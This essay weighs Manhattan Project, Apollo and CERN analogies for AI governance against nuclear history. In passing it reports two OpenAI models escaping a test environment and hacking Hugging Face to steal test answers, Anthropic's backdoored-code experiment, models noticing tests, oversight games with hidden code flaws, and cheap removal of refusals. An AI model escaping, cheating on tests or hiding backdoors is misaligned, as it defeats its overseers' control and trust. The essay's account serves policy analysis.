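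Openness won over foreign audiences better than secrecy did. The Space Review's *Operation Moonglow* summarizes a 2020 book on this history by Teasel Muir-Harmony. In July 1962, more than 500,000 people lined up over four days at a Tokyo department store to see the capsule in which John Glenn had orbited the Earth. Soviet exhibitions, by contrast, displayed models. Later in the decade, American diplomats reported that foreign audiences responded better to a shared human achievement than to a national one, so the publicity shifted to that theme, and people in many countries came to say that "we" had landed on the moon. This goodwill could not make up for the damage that the Vietnam War and racial unrest at home did to America's image.

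Apollo's openness was still a publicity campaign, aimed partly at Soviet citizens. Fominykh (2023), in *The Apollo Space Program in U.S. Public Diplomacy for the Soviet Union*, describes the publicity there as cover for a message that the American economic and social model was superior. Khrushchev had some reason to be suspicious. On this record, an Apollo for AI would probably improve America's standing in third countries more than its relations with China.

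An AI program modeled on Apollo could not be as open as Apollo was. NASA could exhibit a capsule around the world because having one didn't give anyone a space program, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Chessen and Martell accept this and want the most expensive models guarded against theft as national assets.

### Hammond's Manhattan Project for safety

The economist Samuel Hammond keeps the Manhattan Project as the model but makes safety the goal. He proposed the idea in *Politico* in May 2023 and filled in the details a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). In his plan, the government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans to it in confidence and work together on alignment,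 which means getting an AI system to do what people intend. They would train their riskiest models in "air-gapped" government data centers, which have no connection to outside networks, so that a model could not escape onto the internet.

Hammond proposes three tiers of AI work, similar to the safety levels biologists use for laboratories. Companies could keep using and extending existing models freely. Anyone building a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 would have to disclose the plan, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. The largest training runs could take place only in the secure centers. The tiers would probably be defined at first by amounts of computing power, and officials would have to lower the thresholds whenever training became more efficient.

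He was writing a few weeks after an open letter asked AI companies to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4, and he uses the analogy to explain why he disagrees. He says the Manhattan Project tried to master atomic weapons, not slow their development. He thinks AGI is coming unless the whole world cracks down on research, which he considers implausible, and that training costs will keep falling, so companies will be able to afford in a few years the models that only a government can afford today. He therefore argues that the government should build such models early, including ones it has reason to think are dangerous, and learn how they fail before anyone can sell them. Some of the work would involve deliberately training models to behave badly.

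Hammond admits that the project could produce a runaway superintelligence. He would rather run that risk in a controlled setting, and argues that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, "we're either dead anyway" or the project will yield solid evidence for shutting everything down. His argument holds only if somebody else would have built the same model at about the same time. If the government builds it years before private companies would, as Hammond intends, the danger also arrives years earlier. An air gap also doesn't stop a model from manipulating the people who work with it.

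Two of Hammond's assumptions now look wrong. In 2023 he put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, and thought several billion dollars would let the government explore well beyond what companies could justify. Companies now spend far more than that, and even Berg and Ho's national project would get only about two years ahead of the trend. Hammond also thought private firms would find it too risky to train bad models deliberately, but in January 2024 Anthropic published an experiment in which its researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024.

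### What would make a central project safe

Hammond says little about who could stop his project once it was running. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) addresses that problem in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which assumes the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. The proposals draw on interviews with specialists, and Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should take control.

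There are seven features:

- **Reporting.** Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. One precedent is CRITIC, the government's channel for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.
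- **Pauses.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run by telling one designated colleague, who has no contact with the model and so can't fall under its influence. Longer halts need more senior approval.
- **A board.** Civilian technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, decide whether work goes ahead.
- **Auditors and risk forecasters.** One team checks that the project follows its own rules, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
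- **An intelligence and planning office.** It tracks China's progress and prepares for crises, and it stays separate from the builders, who would have a motive to exaggerate the competition.
- **Verification research.** A laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a future treaty, for example through controls inside AI chips.
- **Limits on automated research.** If AI made research 30 times faster, human review might need 30 times the hours, so the project sets a ceiling on the acceleration.

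Before developers train a model, use it internally or put it on any new system, they must give the board a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The board can approve the step only by a supermajority. Nuclear regulators already ask for something similar, requiring reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

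Hastings-Woodhouse treats the original Manhattan Project partly as a set of mistakes to avoid. Its Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the bomb in 1945, heard non-binding advice from a panel of four physicists who were not members, whereas the experts on the new board would have the votes.

Nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following these rules would probably have to pause. Hammond's alternative to a pause would then involve pausing too, and the disagreement would be over when to stop and who decides. A single project has the advantage that no domestic competitor can profit by ignoring its thresholds. A foreign competitor still can, and Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that fear of being overtaken might tempt the project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

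### Objections to a safety project

The Manhattan Project gave thousands of people one test to work toward. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* argues that AI safety has no comparable aim and no shared facility like a particle accelerator, and that the field should grow from the bottom up instead. An early version of the safety moonshot, the "San Francisco Project" in Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023), would gather the best researchers to solve the technical problem before anyone builds AGI. But researchers don't agree on what a solution would look like or how far away it is. Anthropic has written that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. Good behavior in tests is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a model may detect that it is being tested.

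Hastings-Woodhouse replies that measuring that difficulty should be one of the project's central tasks, and Hammond would count a clear failure as a useful result. This is a reasonable answer, but Congress would then be paying for a program whose best advice might be to stop. Kennedy could hardly have won support for Apollo on those terms.

Safety research can also make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much to develop the method, and OpenAI then used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Hammond's project would advance capabilities more directly, by deliberately building stronger models. He defends this by arguing that such models are coming anyway.

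An op-ed in the Las Vegas Review-Journal takes up the Commission's call for a Manhattan Project and urges President Trump to fund several lines of alignment research at once, arguing that this would also preserve America's technological edge. That argument may win political support, but it also gives China good reason to see the safety project as another way of racing.

Any of these projects would also concentrate power by putting the strongest models in one place. Hammond presents the government's own computing centers as a hedge against "runaway corporate power," but this is reassuring only to people who fear companies more than the state. Hastings-Woodhouse mostly sets the subject aside, though one of the crisis plans is for an attempted coup by people inside the project. The board would rule on technical safety but not on how the country used AGI. That limits the board's power and leaves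 the larger decisions with the government.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives a fuller answer in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He proposes keeping the technology in one place but spreading out the decisions about it. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behavior and the level of acceptable risk. The most serious steps would need consent from many parties, as an amendment to the US Constitution needs consent from the states, and randomly chosen people might make some decisions. His precedent is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states share control of very expensive machines, but a superintelligence might confer military power, which a particle accelerator does not.

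### A CERN for AI

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to do research on a scale that no single country could afford, and Chatham House asks whether the same arrangement could make governing AI less political. CERN is a permanent laboratory with no deadline, not a crash program, and people who prefer it to the Manhattan Project usually do so because it suggests cooperation.

In Brundage's version, a growing group of companies and countries would first build chips and data centers that even the most capable governments couldn't break into, because otherwise thieves would get whatever the project built. The members would then pool their safety research, agree on conditions for going further, scale AI well beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute weaker versions around the world. Brundage agrees with Aschenbrenner that a project with a long lead could take its time over safety,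 but unlike him wants the security work announced publicly, since a secret effort would look like an attempt to get ahead of other countries. He isn't sure what to do about military uses, and grants that the United States and China trust each other very little.

The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) adds enforcement. All frontier training would move to one international facility, and a separate agency would let countries accumulate large numbers of chips only if they signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long hoped for something similar. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company agreed to one. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports that he answered "I think so" and said he hoped companies would collaborate scientifically as AGI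 approached. Hammond offered a joint project as the alternative to a pause, while Hassabis sees the two as compatible.

The European Union has used the CERN name for a different purpose. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in Paris in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI." *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations for an institution devoted to trustworthy AI, put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The Commission instead launched RAISE, a virtual institute that links existing research groups, with €107 million, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. That is about 0.3 percent of the think tank's figure. The computer scientist Holger Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens responded by calling for a single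 research center modeled on the real CERN, a proposal summarized in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). They too argued largely from Europe's technological sovereignty.

A week later the European Commission opened a competition to fund one project that would train a frontier model. *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes this as a way to close Europe's gap in advanced AI. That rationale is closer to the American argument for racing than to Brundage's plan, except that Europe is behind.

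The 2026 essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* complains mainly about this drift. It says the label covers both a new European laboratory and a project that would pause and merge the frontier companies. In its view, the laboratory is politically realistic but would start generations behind the leaders and do little for safety, while the merger would help but is very unlikely to happen. A discussion under the essay cites a count by the Simon Institute, a policy organization, which found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label for quite different things.

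The essay's argument depends on the premise that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will. Hammond would reject that, because he thinks it mainly lacks experiments on powerful models. But his project also needs a government willing to compel the companies to take part, and such a government could enforce limits on them instead. The essay recommends doing this through an international treaty that sets red lines for AI now, and later an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

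## The case for restraint: the bomb project as a warning

People who want to slow AI often cite the Manhattan Project scientists who urged international control of atomic technology before anyone had tested a bomb. They also cite a calculation of whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and a failed plan from those years to hand atomic energy to an international authority.

### What the bomb scientists tried

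The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos with the British mission in early 1944 because he feared that Hitler would get a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner that March at which General Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going.

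Many of those colleagues had joined for the same reason, and Rotblat later tried to work out why they stayed. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether their calculations were correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most scientists on the project had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

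Rotblat's departure is a complicated example of restraint. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed him out. Groves was quarreling with the British over French scientists who wanted to visit their old boss in Paris, a known Communist. The head of the British mission could simplify matters by sending home everyone who wasn't British, including Rotblat, who had kept his Polish citizenship. Rotblat published his own account only in 1985, and for some years after leaving he taught nuclear physics to people who would work on Britain's atomic program.

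Wellerstein doesn't doubt Rotblat's convictions, and the part of the account that matters most for AI doesn't depend on them. Fear of a rival brought scientists into the project, and hardly any left when the reason for that fear was gone. A researcher who joins an AI company to help a careful developer reach AGI first could end up in the same position.

Other scientists objected but stayed on the project. On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist James Franck formed a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory in response. Its seven members included Szilard, who had helped start the American program. They finished their report on June 11.

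Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, predicted that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the United States first revealed the bomb. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the first Soviet test came in 1949. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, then offering to renounce it if other nations would accept supervision too. A surprise attack on Japan, they argued, would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein recovers a sentence that censors had blacked out, in which the committee feared that other nations would see the United States as "a nascent Germany." (He isn't quite sure of "nascent.")

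The committee also had a fallback that fits poorly with the report's reputation as a plea for restraint. If international control looked unlikely, they wanted the government to postpone even a demonstration, so that the United States could extend its lead while its rivals were still unsure about the bomb. They objected to revealing the bomb too early and to using it without warning, but did not ask the government to stop making bombs.

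The Interim Committee's four scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, replied on June 16 in the Scientific Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945). They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and disclaimed special competence in political or military questions. The committee agreed on June 21.

Szilard tried once more on July 17, the day after the first test. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even if Japan refused, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself before deciding. The petition was milder than Szilard's first draft, which had opposed any use of the bomb.

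The petition never reached Truman. Groves insisted that it go through official channels. It went from Compton to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). An assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as "Secret." At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. Most of the signers did not work on weapons after the war, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they still objected.

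The Chicago scientists correctly predicted the arms race and were roughly right about its timetable. They also thought the race would probably lead to a nuclear war, which has not happened. Their advice had almost no effect. By the time they gave it, the Army owned the bombs and the decision was nearly made. Advocates of restraint in AI conclude that the people building a technology have to speak up much earlier.

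### The AI workers' statement of July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They said each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

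They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Many were alarmed by a recent incident that Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, compares today's AI researchers with the Manhattan Project's scientists, who saw the danger but felt they had no power to limit it. The comparison fits a junior engineer at OpenAI reasonably well, but the AI petition's signatories also include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, whereas Groves suppressed Szilard's. Amodei could slow his own company now, but the signatories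 argue that this would achieve little while competitors carried on, so they need a government to hold everyone to the same pace.

The request had to be modest because the signatories disagree about a good deal. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the wording far too soft. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Soares's complaint that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz also reproduces a count in which the signatories made up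 about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, discusses the Manhattan Project in a comment reproduced in full in akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* comments (2026). Zhao thinks American companies could coordinate without much trouble and worries more about an arms race with China. Zhao says the bomb's makers thought they might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. Zhao fears that countries racing to build AI will also take "terribly excessive safety risks," which could lead to the loss of key infrastructure or human control.

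The opposing worry is that restraint would give China the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists this among the main obstacles to a slowdown, along with the roughly 40 percent of the stock market that now depends on enthusiasm for AI. Zhao would agree that American restraint alone isn't enough. But the comment leaves out what the physicists did between first imagining the catastrophe and running the test.

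### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would briefly be hotter than the center of the sun. The worry was mainly about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. At such temperatures nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, heating the surrounding air and causing more fusion until the reaction spread around the planet. There was a similar concern about hydrogen in the oceans.

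The physicist Hans Bethe soon concluded that a bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere. Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it mainly as radiation from fast-moving electrons. The fire can sustain itself only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists didn't know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate higher than they thought realistic. Even then, they found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

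The famous odds have a weaker basis, a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Buck wrote that Compton approved the test after calculating the chance of catastrophe as "slightly less" than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Compton decided to go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million, which is a limit rather than a result and is nine times higher. "Slightly less" would make sense as a result just under that limit, so the one in three million figure may be a garbled retelling.

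In either version, the number rests on what a journalist wrote 14 years after the test. The 1946 report compares energies but gives no odds. Bethe told Horgan he had been absolutely certain that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite, but Time quoted him telling a Senate committee after the war that it was "extremely unlikely."

If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, he made a moral judgment that he could not have reached by calculation. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk to all of them equals some 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. A few men would have accepted this risk on behalf of people who had never heard of the project.

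In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed that AI companies calculate a similar figure, the "Compton constant", which he defined as the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. He told *The Guardian* that companies should have to produce a percentage rather than just say they felt good about their systems. He hoped that if several companies arrived at similar figures, governments would find the will to agree on safety rules. His own estimate was about 90 percent.

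It rests partly on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a paper Tegmark wrote with three MIT students on whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They had language models compete in games, such as one where a model hides a flaw in code and another tries to find it. They gave the models chess-style ratings and estimated how the supervisor's chances fell as the gap in ability widened. At a rating gap of 400, where the stronger of two chess players would expect to take 91 percent of the points, the best supervision scheme they considered succeeded only about 52 percent of the time.

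This research is useful, but it can't support a figure of 90 percent by itself. To get from a supervisor missing a flaw in a game to a loss of control of the world, Tegmark has to assume how much stronger one system will be than the other, what the stronger one will try to do, and what other safeguards will be in place. Nobody can yet measure any of these.

The bomb physicists were in a better position than AI developers because they had a single process to consider, knew the laws that governed it, and could assume the worst about the one rate they didn't know. AI developers have no pair of quantities like G and L that they could compare to show that a system is safe however capable it becomes. Much of the danger from AI also depends on what companies, governments and thieves decide to do with the models.

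Even physicists could get such calculations badly wrong. In 1954 the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, expecting a yield equivalent to about six million tons of TNT. It yielded 15 million because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. An estimate that the chance of disaster is three in a million is credible only if the chance that the calculation left something out is about as small.

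AI companies can't calculate Tegmark's number, but they could state in advance how much risk they would accept, as Compton is supposed to have done. Soares says experts are divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2 to 20 percent and those who put it above 90 percent. These estimates are opinions, but even the lowest is more than 6,000 times Compton's supposed limit. A company that shares that estimate and keeps building is applying a much looser standard than the one in the story.

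### What a rival would do

The dangers described so far come from the technology itself. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that an AGI Manhattan Project would also be dangerous because of how other countries would respond. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It is one of 43 works that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

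"Superintelligence Strategy" considers how China would see an American bid for superintelligence. If the United States succeeded and kept control of the system, it could dominate China. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Chinese leaders would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would have good reason to stop the project before it was finished. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, then attack power supplies, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centers, which are too big to hide. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project.

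Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think it could keep the peace. They want governments to make it more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack, building data centers away from cities and allowing some inspection. They oppose a dash for monopoly but still want the United States to compete, and the rest of their strategy is about strengthening American AI and keeping dangerous systems from terrorists.

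The comparison with mutual assured destruction is weak. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and so neither attacked. Under MAIM, a country has to strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone, possibly on the soil of a nuclear power. A government planning such a project might well decide that its rival was bluffing. Hatz also describes a 2022 paper by Baum and colleagues that applies deterrence in the opposite direction, with each country threatening to retaliate against attacks on its AI infrastructure. If that threat were believable, it would protect the data centers that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work.

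Rivals would also struggle to know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a bid for superintelligence may look like a company training its next product. The decisive advance might be a new training method, which satellites could not detect. A rival that waited for certainty could be too late, but acting sooner would risk starting a war over an ordinary commercial product. Sabotage might not achieve much either, because engineers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume elsewhere.

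A defender of MAIM could answer that the threat of sabotage can deter even if the sabotage might fail. A government may hesitate to stake hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that its rival has a fair chance of wrecking.

The history of the 1940s partly supports this argument. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment that was making heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, but Norway and Germany were at war. In peacetime, the Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by spying and building its own bomb. Countries have bombed other countries' nuclear sites since then, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but the targets have been states without nuclear weapons. This history suggests that China would not accept an American monopoly on superintelligence, but it is much less clear that China would attack American data centers to prevent one.

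Restraint by one country alone may make a race more dangerous. Hatz summarizes a mathematical model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, who found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. If only the leader slows down, the others catch up and the race gets closer. They also found that safety research can raise the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Both results are reasons for an agreement that binds all the competitors.

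### The plan for international control

In 1946 the American government offered the world an agreement of that kind. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee, and David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, led its technical advisers, who included Oppenheimer. In their report that March, they rejected a ban policed by inspectors because the same plants can make fuel for power stations and for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess each owner's intentions.

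Their alternative was an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving only safe activities to individual countries. An inspector who found a national uranium mine or enrichment plant would have found a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries, so that a country that seized the plants on its territory would alert the others and gain little advantage.

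Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as his representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added penalties for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and settle the controls later. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

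Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 study of the plan, as Hatz summarizes it, attributes its failure to the start of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political maneuvering in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, put more weight on fairness. They think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they warn that a rival will never consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Soviets had some reason for this suspicion, since they would have had to open their territory while the Americans still had bombs. But Stalin already had his own bomb project under way and might have refused better terms.

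Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless find it encouraging that, between 1944 and 1951, powerful people seriously considered proposals that would normally have sounded naive, including giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. They infer that a shocking new technology can briefly make radical agreements thinkable, and that AI might do so too. They also conclude that secrecy did harm, because it kept officials from thinking the problem through and undermined trust between countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues have since revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea for AI. Others propose treating advanced chips like uranium, as a material whose supply governments could control.

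Boudreaux and colleagues are less hopeful. They point out that the superpowers agreed on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty only when each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They don't expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

Timing may be the hardest part. Hiroshima made international control a serious possibility, but by then one country had the bomb and another was working on it. An agreement on AI would be easier to make fair before anyone has a decisive lead, but that is also when fear gives governments the least reason to sign one. The workers behind the July 2026 statement want the tools ready before that changes.

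## The case that the comparison misleads: AI as a general technology without a finish line

Joseph Martin, a historian of science, and Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, think the atomic bomb is a misleading starting point for arguments about AI, whether they urge speed or restraint. They say AI has more in common with the electrical grid. Companies built the grid piecemeal while people argued about what form it should take and who should control it, and governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. Electricity gradually came to affect almost everything. If AI spreads in the same way, there is no single decisive milestone, like the first atomic test, for the United States to reach before China or for a treaty to prevent.

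### Five differences and one likeness

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, Martin and Halina listed five differences between AI and the Manhattan Project. Some of those differences hold up better today than others.

The funding gap between AI and the bomb has closed. They wrote that no AI project came near the bomb's $30 billion, and doubted that a government would commit so much in peacetime. Their example was the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress canceled in 1993 after its cost had risen to $12 billion. They thought AI might attract investment on the bomb's scale worldwide over several decades. Companies now commit more than $30 billion to data centers in a single year.

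They also pointed out that the bomb's makers could draw on about half a century of atomic physics, while nobody understood the principles behind intelligence in animals or machines. Nobody understands them now either, but companies have kept improving their models.

Two more differences come from the war. Scientists fleeing Central Europe had given the United States an unusually large number of physicists, and the government could put almost all the ones it needed on a single project under military secrecy. AI researchers work for competing for-profit companies, and Martin and Halina suspected that many people calling for a Manhattan Project would be appalled if the government sent the experts to a remote laboratory. Aschenbrenner expects the government to do roughly that. Martin and Halina also doubted that worries about AI could become as intense as the fear of a Nazi bomb, partly because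 AI is so much vaguer than a bomb. Kuiken's warnings about China suggest that some officials can be that worried.

The difference that has held up best is that the bomb's makers had clear problems to solve and knew after the test in New Mexico that they had succeeded. AGI has no such test, and researchers who study animals still can't agree on what counts as general intelligence in a crow or an ape. A developer can choose a narrower target, such as beating the best human at a game, but then the comparison applies only to that program, not to AI as a whole.

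For AI, as for the Manhattan Project, a working device is only part of success. Although Martin and Halina reject the comparison, they expect AI researchers to have as little say over the use of their work as the bomb scientists had. That similarity is the part of the comparison that matters most to advocates of restraint.

### Gibbons on command, safety and framing

Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear politics, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. She thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She argues that examining them shows the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a crash program would give it less of both.

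Gibbons finds the comparison partly useful on command and control, because the head of an AI company, like a president with nuclear weapons, can make an enormously consequential decision alone. But a president's order could kill millions of people within half an hour, while any harm from releasing a model would come later, from strangers who use it to attack power grids or develop biological weapons. She quotes two other experts who say nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a capability.

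Nuclear weapons and AI also pose different safety problems. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point explains that nuclear security ultimately means controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also means controlling the system itself, which, unlike a warhead, might outwit its makers.

The Manhattan Project framing does the most harm by implying that AI development has a finish line. Groves had done his job once the bomb worked, but an AI company with a working model still has to find out what the model will do, and to keep finding out as millions of people use it in ways nobody tested.

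### One model, many uses

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, or both helpful and harmful ones. Nuclear fission and AI are dual use in very different ways, though people who compare them often treat this as a point in common.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) describe a sharp distinction between the materials needed for nuclear power and those needed for nuclear weapons. A reactor can run safely on fuel that could never explode, while a bomb needs uranium enriched much further or plutonium extracted from spent fuel. They say this is why the United States can supply nearly 50 countries with fuel and reactors in return for their agreement not to enrich uranium themselves.

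Klyman and Piliero overstate how clearly peaceful nuclear technology can be separated from military nuclear technology. They say extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but France extracts it and burns it in power stations. As Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers recognized, a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. But an inspector with a sample can at least tell the two fuels apart, because most reactor fuel contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and bomb fuel usually contains about 90 percent.

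No measurement separates a peaceful AI model from a dangerous one. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists make new drugs and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The overlap is even closer in software, where a model that finds a flaw for a program's owner to fix has also found the flaw an attacker needs. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo this with further training.

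The evidence suggests it would be hard to build a model that is good at programming but bad at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees skill at cyberattacks emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, so developers no longer have to train for it. A country that promises not to enrich uranium gives up one industrial process and can still have electricity, but a company that promised not to build a model capable of hacking would have to give up much of what its customers pay for.

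### No moment of victory

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that a bomb's strategic value is binary. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 largely to keep Iran from getting its first one. AI's value is continuous, like that of engines or machine guns, which benefit an army mainly when they are better than its enemy's.

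Rivals would also find it hard to tell who was ahead. In 1949, paper filters on American and British weather planes picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. According to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior American officials still refused to believe that their monopoly was over. Nothing like those filters exists for superintelligence, and people may recognize it only gradually, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence.

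AISI measures AI hacking ability by estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself with 80 percent reliability, based on how long those tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that pace too. Progress this fast is alarming, but there is no point on this scale at which one country has won and can stop.

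The lack of a finish line is equally awkward for both sides. Advocates of racing can't say when the emergency would end, and advocates of restraint have to decide where along a gradual progression to draw a line, then defend that choice. Hammond's tiers based on computing power are one attempt to draw it. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's center for international security, instead compares AI to nuclear winter, an uncertain chain of disruptions spreading through global systems. It blames all-or-nothing thinking for some of the most dangerous episodes of the arms race.

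### Are AI chips like uranium?

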